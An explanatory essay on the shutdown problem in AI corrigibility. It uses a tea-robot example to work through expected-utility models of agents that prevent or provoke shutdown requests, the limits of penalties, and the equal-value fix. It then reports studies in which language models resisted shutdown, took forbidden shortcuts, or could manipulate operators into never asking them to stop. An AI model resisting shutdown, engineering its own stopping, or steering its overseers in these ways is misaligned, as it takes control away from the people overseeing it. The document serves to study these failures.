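# Why valuing stopping and finishing equally does not make an AI agent neutral about being asked to stop

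## The instruction to do a task and stop if asked

The shutdown problem is the puzzle of how to design an artificial agent that pursues a goal competently, stops when people ask it to, and leaves it up to them whether to ask. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) stated the problem formally in *Corrigibility*, and later work starts from their statement. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and chose shutdown as a small case in which to study that property.

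Suppose someone tells a household robot to make a cup of tea and to stop if she asks. She adds the second part because a child may run into the kitchen, or she may notice that the robot has picked up the wrong kettle. The instruction covers both the case in which she says nothing and the case in which she speaks up, but it leaves out the robot's own influence on which case occurs. The robot could shut the kitchen door so that she never sees the child. If it stood to gain from being stopped, it could also drop a cup on purpose so that she stops it. *AI "stop button" problem* (Miles, 2017) presents the puzzle to a general audience as a question about how to fit an on/off switch to a general AI.

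Whether the robot would do either of these things depends on how it chooses, and most of the theory assumes that it maximises expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the act leads to it. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella on a day with a 0.6 chance of rain. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because the walker stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10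 = 4, so the walker takes the umbrella.

In this example, rain is what decision theorists call a state, something outside the chooser's control that affects how things turn out. A request to stop, however, comes from a person, and the robot can affect what she sees, hears and can reach. A robot that knows enough about households to make tea in one may also know that she is more likely to interrupt when she can see the kettle. It then has a separate probability of a request for each action it might take, rather than a single forecast like the walker's. It uses those probabilities in its calculations like any others, even if nobody programmed it to take an interest in the request.

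*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* makes the same point with a casino example. A gambler wins $100 if a die shows six and $10 otherwise, which is worth $25 on average. The house offers to replace the die with a coin and leave the prizes unchanged. This raises the average to $55, so the gambler accepts. The gambler doesn't have to dislike the $10 prize to want a better chance at $100, and the robot doesn't have to fear death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that an agent built to make paperclips resists being switched off because it expects fewer paperclips if it is off, and that it needs no separate goal of survival.

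Statements here about what a robot wants or prefers are shorthand. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) invites readers who object to such language to imagine an agent that merely acts as if it wanted things, and that is enough for the argument.

### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues reduce the situation to three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, which shows whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. For every first action, the agent assigns each observation a probability, p(o; a₁). Including a₁ matters because it lets the chance of a press vary with what the agent does beforehand.

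The agent works backwards. For each combination of first action and observation, it finds the final action with the highest utility; call that A₂(a₁, o). It then scores each first action by the utility it expects to end up with:

expected utility of a₁ = the sum, over all observations o, of p(o; a₁) × U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o))

and takes the first action with the highest score. The tea robot would decide what to do about the kitchen door in this way, having already worked out what it would do with the kettle if she asked it to stop and what it would do if she did not.

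The designers still have to supply the function U, and they start with two utility functions. Task utility (U_N in the paper) scores outcomes by how well the agent does its task. It is the designers' first attempt to write down what they want, and they want a button because they do not trust it. Shutdown utility (U_S) scores outcomes by how well the agent stops once someone presses the button. In the simplest version, it equals c_high if the final action is a shutdown and c_low if it is anything else, with c_high the larger. The obvious way to formalize "make the tea, but stop if I ask" is to let U equal task utility if nobody presses the button and shutdown utility if somebody does.

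Programmers can make a simple machine stop by writing a routine that halts it when the button is pressed. But Arbital points out that an agent that can edit its own code and still aims only at paperclips will see that the routine leads to fewer paperclips, and will remove it. If U itself rewards shutting down after a press, the agent has a reason to keep the routine, and even to write one if none exists.

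Soares and colleagues then list what U should achieve. In plain words:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. The agent has an incentive to build other agents, its own successors included, only so far as those agents obey shutdown commands too.
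5. Otherwise, the agent maximises task utility.

They knew of no utility function that meets all five. People still judge proposals against the list. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to satisfy the first three requirements and the last, with an extension for the fourth. Others have shortened the list. Thornley works with a three-part version that leaves out the agent's successors. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) refers to a shutdown request, which need not come from a button. He also drops the ban on causing one, since it may not be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. That exception is reasonable for an agent that has noticed a real danger, but more worrying for one that would create a danger to get itself stopped, which the third requirement rules out.

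### Preferring to stop and preferring to be asked

Suppose a finished cup is worth 10 to the tea robot if its owner never asks it to stop. If she does ask, stopping is worth 4 and carrying on is worth 0, so the robot stops, as she intended.

Before she has said anything, the robot expects her to ask it to stop with probability 0.3 if the kitchen door is open and 0.1 if it is shut. Leaving the door open has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and shutting it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so the robot shuts the door. If she calls out anyway, it puts the kettle down at once.

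There is no disobedience anywhere in this story. The robot prefers stopping to carrying on, given that she has asked. It also prefers that she not ask. These are separate preferences, and in the model they rest on separate comparisons. Whether the agent stops after a press depends on how c_high compares with c_low. Whether it would rather have the press happen depends on how c_high compares with the task utility it could get if nobody pressed. Add 100 to both c_high and c_low, and the agent behaves after a press just as it did before, because adding a constant to a utility function never changes which option comes out on top. Its attitude to the press itself may reverse completely. The tea robot would now get 104 for stopping on request against 10 for a cup of tea, and it would start looking for ways to alarm its owner. (Soares and colleagues prove a theorem for each direction, one for a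 c_high that is too low and one for a c_high that is too high.)

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define obeying a shutdown request separately from influencing whether the request is made. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot decides how to steer the conversation, which affects whether the person tells it to stop, and whether to comply when she does or open a new chat window and carry on. They call a system obedient if it shuts down with probability 1 when an outside intervention sets the request to "shut down". Because the intervention fixes the request, the definition doesn't limit how the chatbot influences requests in ordinary use. A chatbot could flatter its user for hours so that she never tells it to stop, and still count as perfectly obedient. Carey and Everitt therefore also require that the person ask for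 shutdown whenever she should expect a worse outcome from letting the system continue than from stopping it. They further require that shutting the system down do no harm, because otherwise an agent could make itself so indispensable that a sensible person would never ask.

Thorstad draws a similar distinction using the example of a dog that has picked up something foul. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once his owner has told him to drop it, he would rather drop it, and he does. Thorstad calls the first preference unconditional and the second conditional, and objects that formal arguments about shutdown have described only the unconditional kind. A request to stop gives an agent evidence that carrying on could go badly, and an agent that cares about what people want will also mind defying them.

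This seems right about an agent that someone has already asked to stop. But in the 2015 model the agent first acts before any request, when a preference that depends on having been asked does not yet apply. A dog that always drops things on command may still learn to carry them behind a hedge before the command comes. An agent that cared enough about its owner's wishes might also make sure she could ask it to stop, but it would do so because of that concern, not because it was willing to stop once asked. Thorstad's own list of requirements includes a separate clause against preventing requests, which would be hard to explain if obeying them were enough.

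### What counts as an incentive

In this literature, an agent has an incentive to take one action over another only in the sense that U gives the first a higher expected utility. So the agent has an incentive to prevent the request when an action that makes the request less likely has higher expected utility than the baseline of leaving the matter alone, as shutting the door did (9.4 against 8.2). It has an incentive to provoke the request when an action that makes the request more likely has higher expected utility than that baseline. In the baseline Thornley describes, the agent leaves the button unmanipulated and people keep total control over it.

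An agent can lower the chance that the button is pressed without manipulating anyone. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra care to make a new subagent corrigible, which reassures its programmers and so makes them less likely to press the button. An incentive is also only a comparison between two actions, and the agent may prefer a third action to both. Thornley notes that the 2015 theorems establish incentives of this kind, while his own specify conditions under which an agent will act on them.

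*Agent Incentives* (2021), a paper on causal models of decision-making, says that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when controlling that variable would be both useful to the agent and possible for it. A designer can remove the incentive by removing either condition. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is safe to switch off because it doesn't represent the possibility of being switched off and couldn't prevent it even if it did. That approach seems unavailable for an agent with free run of a house or the internet. Making stopping and finishing equally valuable is an attempt to remove the usefulness instead, so that the agent could still control whether it is asked to stop but would gain nothing by doing so.

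Although people care about how the agent behaves, Soares and colleagues want it to have no incentive to block the button or deceive the programmers. They think that adding a penalty for these actions to U is a bad plan. The agent would still gain from keeping the programmers from pressing the button, so it would look for methods that the definition of "deceiving" happens to miss. Soares and colleagues regard any code that runs such a search as dangerous, even if everyone expects the search to fail. Carey and Everitt prefer to define their conditions by what the agent does, partly because a tester can then check them without access to the agent's internals. Both positions have merit, since behavioural tests don't cover situations that nobody thought to test, and reasoning about incentives depends on the assumption that the agent maximises something.

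### What the model takes for granted

The largest assumption is that the agent has a utility function, has a probability for every observation given every action, and picks the action with the highest expected utility without error. Two further assumptions are that the button works, meaning that a press reaches the agent and the agent recognizes it, and that there is only one occasion to press it. Soares and colleagues say twice that they do not expect to attach literal shutdown buttons to real agents by these methods. They offer a toy model for studying how to avert bad incentives, and they think it quite likely that the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning "will look nothing like" theirs.

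In the model, the programmers already have a shutdown utility function, an assumption described in a footnote as unrealistic. For a program on a single computer that has barely affected the outside world, stopping could mean saving its state to disk and cutting the power. But if an agent halfway through putting up a building lets go of the heavy machinery as soon as the signal arrives, it may endanger people nearby. If it must first take down everything it has started, parts of it will have to keep running for hours or days after it is told to stop.

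## Stopping valued below or above finishing

The tea robot shut the kitchen door because a finished cup was worth 10 to it and stopping on request was worth only 4. Shutting the door took nothing away from making the tea, but influencing a request usually takes something away from the task, such as time or materials. Soares and colleagues prove two theorems showing that an agent's devotion to its task can't be relied on to prevent such influence. The agent will sacrifice part of its task to prevent the request if stopping is worth little enough to it, and to provoke the request if stopping is worth enough.

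The same example can illustrate both theorems. An agent has a task worth 10. By default, someone will ask it to stop with probability 0.5. The agent can change that probability to 0.1 or 0.9, but doing so reduces the value of the finished task to 9. Let s be the value of stopping on request, written c_high in the paper.

### Paying to prevent the request

Theorem 1 compares two first actions. The default, a*, here means leaving the matter alone. The other, a⁻, makes the request less likely but lowers the value of the task if no request comes. By the theorem, a⁻ has a higher expected utility than a* whenever c_high is below a certain number, ζ (zeta).

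The proof begins with the expected utility of the default, α. Writing v(a) for the task utility the agent gets after first action a if nobody asks it to stop,

α = p(no request; a*) × v(a*) + p(request; a*) × c_high

In the example, this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × s, or 5 + 0.5s. The last term contains c_high because the agent stops if someone asks it to.

The next line gives the expected utility of the preventing act, β. Its cost in task value is χ (chi), which is 1 here.

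β = p(no request; a⁻) × (v(a*) − χ) + p(request; a⁻) × c_high

In the example this is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × s, or 8.1 + 0.1s. The loss appears only in the first term, because if someone stops the agent, it gets c_high no matter how much of the task it has already thrown away.

Soares and colleagues then rewrite β in terms of α. They write δ (delta) for how much the act raises the probability of no request, here 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

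β = α − p(no request; a*) × χ + δ × (v(a⁻) − c_high)

With probability 0.5 nobody would have asked anyway, and the agent has wasted 1 unit. With probability 0.4 the act turns a request into no request, so that the agent gets 9 where it would have got s. Preventing pays if the second amount is larger than the first, and solving for the value of stopping at which they are equal gives the threshold:

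ζ = v(a⁻) − p(no request; a*) × χ / δ = 9 − (0.5 × 1) / 0.4 = 7.75

Comparing the two expected utilities directly gives the same answer. The agent prefers 8.1 + 0.1s to 5 + 0.5s exactly when 3.1 is greater than 0.4s, or when s is less than 7.75.

The claim that "there is a number" is weaker than it may seem, because each act has its own ζ, which can be very low if the act barely changes the probability of a request. If an act used up 1 unit of task value and lowered that probability only from 0.5 to 0.45, ζ would be 9 − 0.5/0.05 = −1, and even an agent that got nothing from stopping would not take it. But the designers have to choose c_high without knowing which acts the agent will come across, and a single effective act that uses little task value is enough to give the agent a reason to interfere with the request.

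*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* returns to its casino example to show that the proof doesn't depend on anything specific to shutdown. A gambler has an even chance of winning $100 or $10, for an average of $55. The house offers to cut the larger prize to $90 and raise its probability to three-quarters, for an average of $70. The gambler accepts a smaller top prize for a better chance of winning it, and an agent makes the same trade when it gives up a unit of its task to avoid being stopped.

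### Paying to provoke it

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which the costly act, a⁺, makes the request more likely. By the theorem, there is a value of c_high above which the agent prefers a⁺ to the default. In the example, provoking the request has an expected utility of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × s, or 0.9 + 0.9s. The agent prefers this to the default's 5 + 0.5s when 0.4s > 4.1, or s > 10.25.

| Value of stopping (s) | Leave alone | Prevent | Provoke |
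|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 7.75 | 8.875 | 8.875 | 7.875 |
| 10.25 | 10.125 | 9.125 | 10.125 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

When s is between the two thresholds, the agent neither prevents nor provokes the request. The lower threshold, below which it prevents the request, is 2.25 less than the task's value of 10, while the upper threshold, above which it provokes one, is only 0.25 more. This is because both acts reduce the task's value by 1, which matters to the agent only if it finishes the task. It finishes nine times in ten after preventing the request and one time in ten after provoking it, so its average loss is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

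In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) produced both kinds of behaviour in a simulation. The agent runs a car factory and earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production. After the press, each petrol car reduces its reward by 2. If the agent does not interfere, people press the button at the end of the sixth time step. In any step, it can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press. At 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the agent lobbied for a later press; at 2.5, 3 and 3.5, it lobbied for an earlier one; and at 2, it did not lobby. The button changes the agent's goal rather than stopping the agent, but the incentives have the same structure. The simulated agent predicts its toy universe perfectly,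 so the runs illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence of how any existing system behaves.

Thornley reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions about how an agent chooses. In Thorstad's summary of Thornley's first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. It reliably prevents a press if it prefers what it expects to get without one, and reliably causes a press if it prefers what it expects to get after one. In this theorem, the agent loses nothing by influencing the button, so even a slight preference is enough.

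*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* infers an agent's preferences from the behaviour that people want. They want an agent that turns down every chance to spend resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed. Such an agent would show that it is indifferent between the two cases, or that it has no preference between them at all.

### Doing harm in order to be stopped

An agent that wants to be stopped is probably only a nuisance if it can reach its own button, because it will switch itself off whenever anyone needs it. But designers who worry about tampering will put the button out of the agent's reach, and then the agent can get it pressed only by influencing the people who control it. Those people press the button when they see the agent doing something bad. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent may therefore do harm on purpose to get them to press it.

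Suppose stopping is worth 15, which is 5 more than the task, and the agent can again raise the probability of a request from 0.5 to 0.9. Leaving the probability alone is worth 12.5. If provoking the request lowers the task's value by x, provoking it is worth 0.1 × (10 − x) + 0.9 × 15, or 14.5 − 0.1x, and the agent prefers it as long as x is below 20. It would therefore accept an act that reduced the task's value from 10 to almost −10. If stopping is instead worth 5, which is 5 less than the task, the agent will give up at most about 2.2 units of task value to lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.1. Task utility presumably counts wrecked kitchens and frightened owners as bad, but it hardly restrains the first agent, because that agent expects to be stopped before the result counts.

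This depends on the simple shutdown utility of the 2015 example, which looks only at whether the agent's final action is a shutdown. A function that also marked the agent down for the damage it had done would make provoking more expensive, though the designers would have to say in advance what counts as damage. There is also something to be said on the other side. An agent that succeeds in provoking a request ends up switched off, while an agent that succeeds in preventing one is still running, possibly with a bad goal. Which fault is worse depends on how much harm people have to see before they act. (Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, published in 2025, propose giving agents a desire for shutdown on purpose.)

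### Penalties for interfering

Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself. An obvious response is to make it care about the manipulation too, by subtracting some utility for deceiving its designers, more for blocking the button, and still more for building new agents without buttons.

Suppose stopping is worth 4. In the running example, the agent gets 7 from leaving the matter alone and 8.5 from preventing the request. A penalty of 2 for blocking the button lowers the second figure to 6.5, so the agent leaves the button alone. But suppose the designers overlooked another way to lower the probability of the request to 0.1, and that it reduces the task's value by 2. This method is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6, which is more than 7, so the agent uses it. Raising the penalty from 2 to 2,000 changes nothing,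 because the penalty does not apply to this act. The agent would give up as much as about 2.67 units of task value to use any method the penalty does not cover.

Soares and colleagues reject penalties because the agent looks for a method that the penalty does not cover. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster whose heating coil burns the bread. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern: if designers penalise the act an agent ranks highest, its next choice may be the most similar act that escapes the penalty.

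This objection does not prove that penalties must fail, because it depends on the agent finding an unlisted method that would lose it less than it stands to gain. If every method left open lost the agent in the example more than 2.67 units, it would not interfere with the request. For a limited agent in a small and well-understood setting, a list of penalties might be good enough. The objection becomes stronger as the agent becomes better at finding methods than its designers are at listing them, and the 2015 paper is about agents of that kind. Soares and colleagues' refusal to run such a search even when they expect it to fail is a judgement about sensible engineering and does not follow from the theorems.

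Designers could avoid the list by penalising the agent for every reduction in the probability of a request, whatever caused it. In the example, turning a request into no request is worth at most 10 − 4 = 6 to the agent, so a penalty of 6 per unit of probability would cancel the gain from any method, including ones nobody has thought of. But an agent also makes a request less likely by doing its job well. A robot that picks up the right kettle gives its owner less cause to interrupt, and a penalty above 6 would give it a reason to pick up the wrong one. If the penalty applied to changes in both directions, an agent that was doing well might have to do something alarming to keep the probability where it was. A penalty of exactly 6 avoids this, but only because it makes stopping and finishing worth the same to the agent.

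*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether an agent could learn the intended restriction from enough examples of penalties, and so infer any that its designers left out. That might work, but the agent could also learn that it should manipulate the person who supplies the examples. A reader's comment on it gives a real example of the original problem. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame. The organisers' rule changes acted as patches, but several times the program found a similar strategy that the new rules allowed.

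### Telling language models to allow shutdown

Language models have no explicit task utility or shutdown utility that anyone could adjust. Researchers can still give a model a task, tell it that a shutdown is coming, and count how often it allows the shutdown. They can also add an instruction to allow the shutdown, though this neither imposes a penalty nor guarantees compliance. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can halt AI agents, describes an instruction as one more consideration that the model weighs, however firmly someone words it.

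Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran the best-known test on thirteen models and reported it in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). According to Thorstad, they gave each model a series of maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. When not instructed to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

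An instruction in the user's message to comply with the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced its rate to 67%, and telling it that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced the rate to 2%. Schlatter and colleagues, quoted in *The Law of Stop*, found that most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message.

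In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for the cause. They built a similar test for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away. This measure is stricter than Schlatter and colleagues', so the rates are not directly comparable. With no advance warning, Gemini complied 7% of the time. When the researchers told it in the first message that a shutdown notice might appear and that it must comply, it complied 84% of the time. In the remaining runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress.

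Rajamanoharan and Nanda then changed the wording again. The new message said that allowing shutdown took precedence over every other instruction and that the model could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they added that someone would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. In 500 runs with each version, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown either. All three models also always complied when the request came after they had submitted their answers.

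The results are evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda blame ambiguity, because a user had told the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it finishing them. They do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. When they tried Schlatter and colleagues' clearer prompts in the same test, those prompts worked less well than their own. The setup may also have been too obviously a test. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini had received a warning and failed to comply, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge.

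One reader objected that a model might well work out that avoiding shutdown is useful for its task but care more about following explicit instructions. The reader argued that instructions can block one unwanted behaviour at a time, and that this will not keep working as models become more capable. Someone replying on behalf of the researchers distinguished a general tendency towards self-preservation from the narrower reasoning that shutdown would prevent the model from doing its given task, and said that this narrower reasoning, together with following instructions, was enough to explain their results.

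Theorem 1 requires only that the agent value finishing its task more than stopping; the agent in the proof has no wish to survive. If Rajamanoharan and Nanda are right about the cause, the models that resisted did so for roughly the same reason, and clearer wording in the prompt changed what they took their assignment to be. The theorem treats the agent's values as fixed while it looks for the best act, whereas part of what functions as a language model's values comes from the prompt.

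Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to remove some of the ambiguity. They class the earlier shutdown test as confounded, meaning it could not separate a tendency to resist from confusion about the instructions. Their seven tasks resemble office and server work, and each has an official procedure and a shortcut that would help the agent succeed. In most versions the rules forbid the shortcut. Some shortcuts interfere with shutdown controls, and others take someone else's money or computing time. Ten models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these.

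The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that the models could succeed only by taking the shortcut. One would expect this from an agent that weighs what it stands to gain. Raising the value of the task also raises the threshold in Theorem 1, but telling the models that success was critical produced no comparable increase. Perhaps being told this did not change how much the models cared about the task, or perhaps they were not weighing values in this way at all.

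### ShutdownMod

In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues describe a way to turn almost any record of an agent at work into a shutdown test. They cut the record off, insert a message telling the agent to stop, and see how the model responds. It can stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the message comes from its authorised operator. The check matters because an agent told to stop mid-task may reasonably suspect that an outsider planted the message.

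The experiment covered seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions of developers working with a coding assistant). Using six stop messages and ten points of interruption gave 63,000 planned tests. Models postponed, refused or kept working in 0.8% of responses on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

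Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the agent could not check the message, with 300 responses for each model on each benchmark. In another set, they hid a stop message in files and query results that the agent read while working. The right response in those tests was to ignore the message and carry on.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped by hidden message |
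|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

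The percentages in the table are non-compliance rates, which do not include every failure to stop. Biyani and colleagues separately categorize responses that neither stopped nor did any further work. On Terminal-Bench with the check available, Fable 5 had a non-compliance rate of 0.0% but registered a stop in only 93.9% of responses. Qwen stopped in 73.9%.

Doubt about the sender explains only part of the resistance. It was the most common stated reason on Terminal-Bench, at 38.6% of non-compliant responses, and most of those came from Qwen, which seldom used the check in these cases. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the sender, although in some of these the agent accepted the request but chose the wrong command. In about a quarter of all non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the agent said that its task came first. Some agents treated a warning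 about their budget as a reason to work faster. Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort these explanations into categories, and they caution that an agent's explanation does not establish its motive.

If agents weighed finishing the task against stopping, one might expect them to resist more as they neared the end. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed.

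### Neither values nor provoked requests

None of these studies measures how much a model values stopping. An agent's obedience after a request doesn't depend on how it values stopping compared with finishing, so a model that always complies could value stopping at far below 7.75 or far above 10.25. In Schlatter and colleagues' test, it is also unclear which comparison matters. A model that carries on is disobeying a request if the notice is the request, but preventing one if the notice only announces a request still to come. To find a model's thresholds, a tester would have to offer it ways of changing the odds of a request, vary how much it must give up to use them, and see where its choices change.

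ShutdownMod cannot show whether an agent would try to influence whether it is asked to stop, because the test's controller sends the request whatever the agent has done. The test measures roughly what Carey and Everitt call obedience. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. They suggest that future tests give agents some influence over whether and when the request comes.

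An agent that provoked the request to stop would also pass, since it would stop as soon as someone asked. None of the four studies tests for this. In the maths tests, a model complies by requesting the next problem, which also triggers the shutdown, so a model that valued being stopped above finishing would get a perfect score. The shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* are ways of getting the task done, so such a model would have no reason to take them. The hidden messages in ShutdownMod come closest, because stopping there is a mistake. But the researchers planted those messages, and a model that follows one may just be following the latest instruction. A test for provoked requests would need a model that gains something from being stopped and can get someone to stop it only by giving something up.

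## Stopping and finishing given one fixed equal value

In the running example, where the finished task is worth 10, the agent leaves the request alone as long as stopping is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. The natural choice within that range is 10, which makes the two values equal. Soares and colleagues make this choice for their simplest model, in equation (10) of their paper:

c_high = the maximum, over all first actions a₁ and final actions a₂, of U_N(a₁, no request, a₂)

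Stopping on request is worth the most that the task could yield if nobody asked the agent to stop. The designers calculate this fixed equal value in advance, and the agent gets it for stopping, whatever it did beforehand.

Leaving the request alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Preventing it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.1, and provoking it is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9. So the agent leaves the request alone, and would still do so even if each of the other two acts took away a hundredth of a unit instead of 1.

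### Why the equation seems to work

In the simplest model the agent can observe only two things: that someone has pressed the button, or that nobody has. It faces no other uncertainty, so it knows exactly what each first action will yield if no request comes, v(a₁). Write M for the maximum in equation (10). Stopping is also worth M, and a little algebra gives

expected utility of a₁ = M − p(no request; a₁) × (M − v(a₁))

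The last bracket is the shortfall, which measures how far a plan is from doing the task perfectly. Neither the shortfall nor the probability can be negative, so no plan is worth more than M. Doing the task perfectly is worth exactly M however likely the request is, so an agent that can do this gains nothing by giving up part of its task to influence the request. Soares and colleagues describe this in terms of "steering". The agent has no reason to steer towards either case, because the same expected utility is available whether or not the request comes.

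Holtman's simulated car factory nearly met these conditions, which helps explain why its agent did not lobby when the two rewards were equal.

### Making the request certain

Soares and colleagues do not discuss another, less welcome consequence of the formula. If the agent finds a way to make the request certain, the probability of no request is zero, so the product of that probability and the shortfall is also zero, however large the shortfall is.

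| Plan | Task value if no request comes | Chance of no request | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task perfectly | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Spoil a tenth of it and make the request certain | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Spoil all of it and make the request certain | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wreck the kitchen and make the request certain | −1,000 | 0 | 10 |

A tea robot that gives stopping and finishing the same fixed value is indifferent between making a perfect cup of tea and wrecking the kitchen so that its owner is sure to stop it. In the model, the agent picks an action with the highest expected utility, and here four plans tie. Designers could add a rule that the agent settles ties in favour of the task. That would be enough if the plans tied exactly, but they do so only if the agent is certain to do the task perfectly.

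Suppose instead that the task succeeds nine times in ten and is worth nothing when it fails. Its expected value is then 9, while stopping is worth 10. Leaving the request alone is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.5, and making the request certain is worth 10. Raising the probability of a request to 0.9 is also better than leaving it alone, even if doing so lowers the task's expected value by 1, because the plan is worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. This remains true as long as the agent gives up less than 4 units of the task's expected value.

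The designers could instead treat the best plan's average yield, 9, as "the most the task can yield" and set the value of stopping to match. This is a fair reading of equation (10), because the simplest model leaves nothing to chance except whether the request comes, so the task utility must already include any risk of failure. Carrying out the plan perfectly and making the request certain would then be worth the same to the agent. But to choose the right number, the designers must know in advance the agent's own estimate of its success rate. If they assume 90% and the agent estimates 85%, the task is worth 8.5 to it and stopping is worth 9, so it again prefers to make the request certain.

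Miles makes a similar point with his tea robot. If the robot gets the same reward for having its button pressed as for making the tea, it may press the button itself because that is easier or quicker. Equation (10) contains no term for ease or speed, but either could break the tie. If a reward of 10 loses 1% of its value for every minute the robot waits, it is worth about 9.5 for a cup that takes five minutes and the full 10 for an immediate press. Difficulty lowers the chance of earning the reward at all. A robot that has to get ten steps right, each with a 99% chance of success, finishes the cup only about 90% of the time, whereas pressing a button within reach takes one step.

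### What happens when the task's value changes

The designers choose the fixed value before the agent starts work, but the agent keeps learning how much value it can expect from its task. Suppose the value of stopping stays at 10, influencing the request still reduces task value by 1 unit, and the probabilities are the same as before.

| Task now worth | Leave alone | Prevent | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
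| 5 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 18.1 | 10.9 |

If the robot learns that guests are coming, so that a pot of tea is worth 20, it shuts the kitchen door to keep its owner from stopping it. If it finds that the milk is sour and the best cup it can make is worth 5, it drops something to make its owner stop it. At first it had no reason to do either, and its utility function is the same in all three rows.

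It takes less bad news than good news about the task to cause trouble. With stopping valued at 10, the agent leaves the request alone while the task is worth between 9.75 and 12.25. The task's value has to rise more than 2.25 above 10 before the agent prevents the request, but fall only slightly more than 0.25 below 10 before the agent provokes one.

To illustrate the problem, Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts out indifferent to being shut down and then wins the lottery. It can now expect to achieve much more, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown. They also describe the opposite case, in which an initially indifferent agent comes to expect less from its task and causes its shutdown button to be pressed to avoid the loss.

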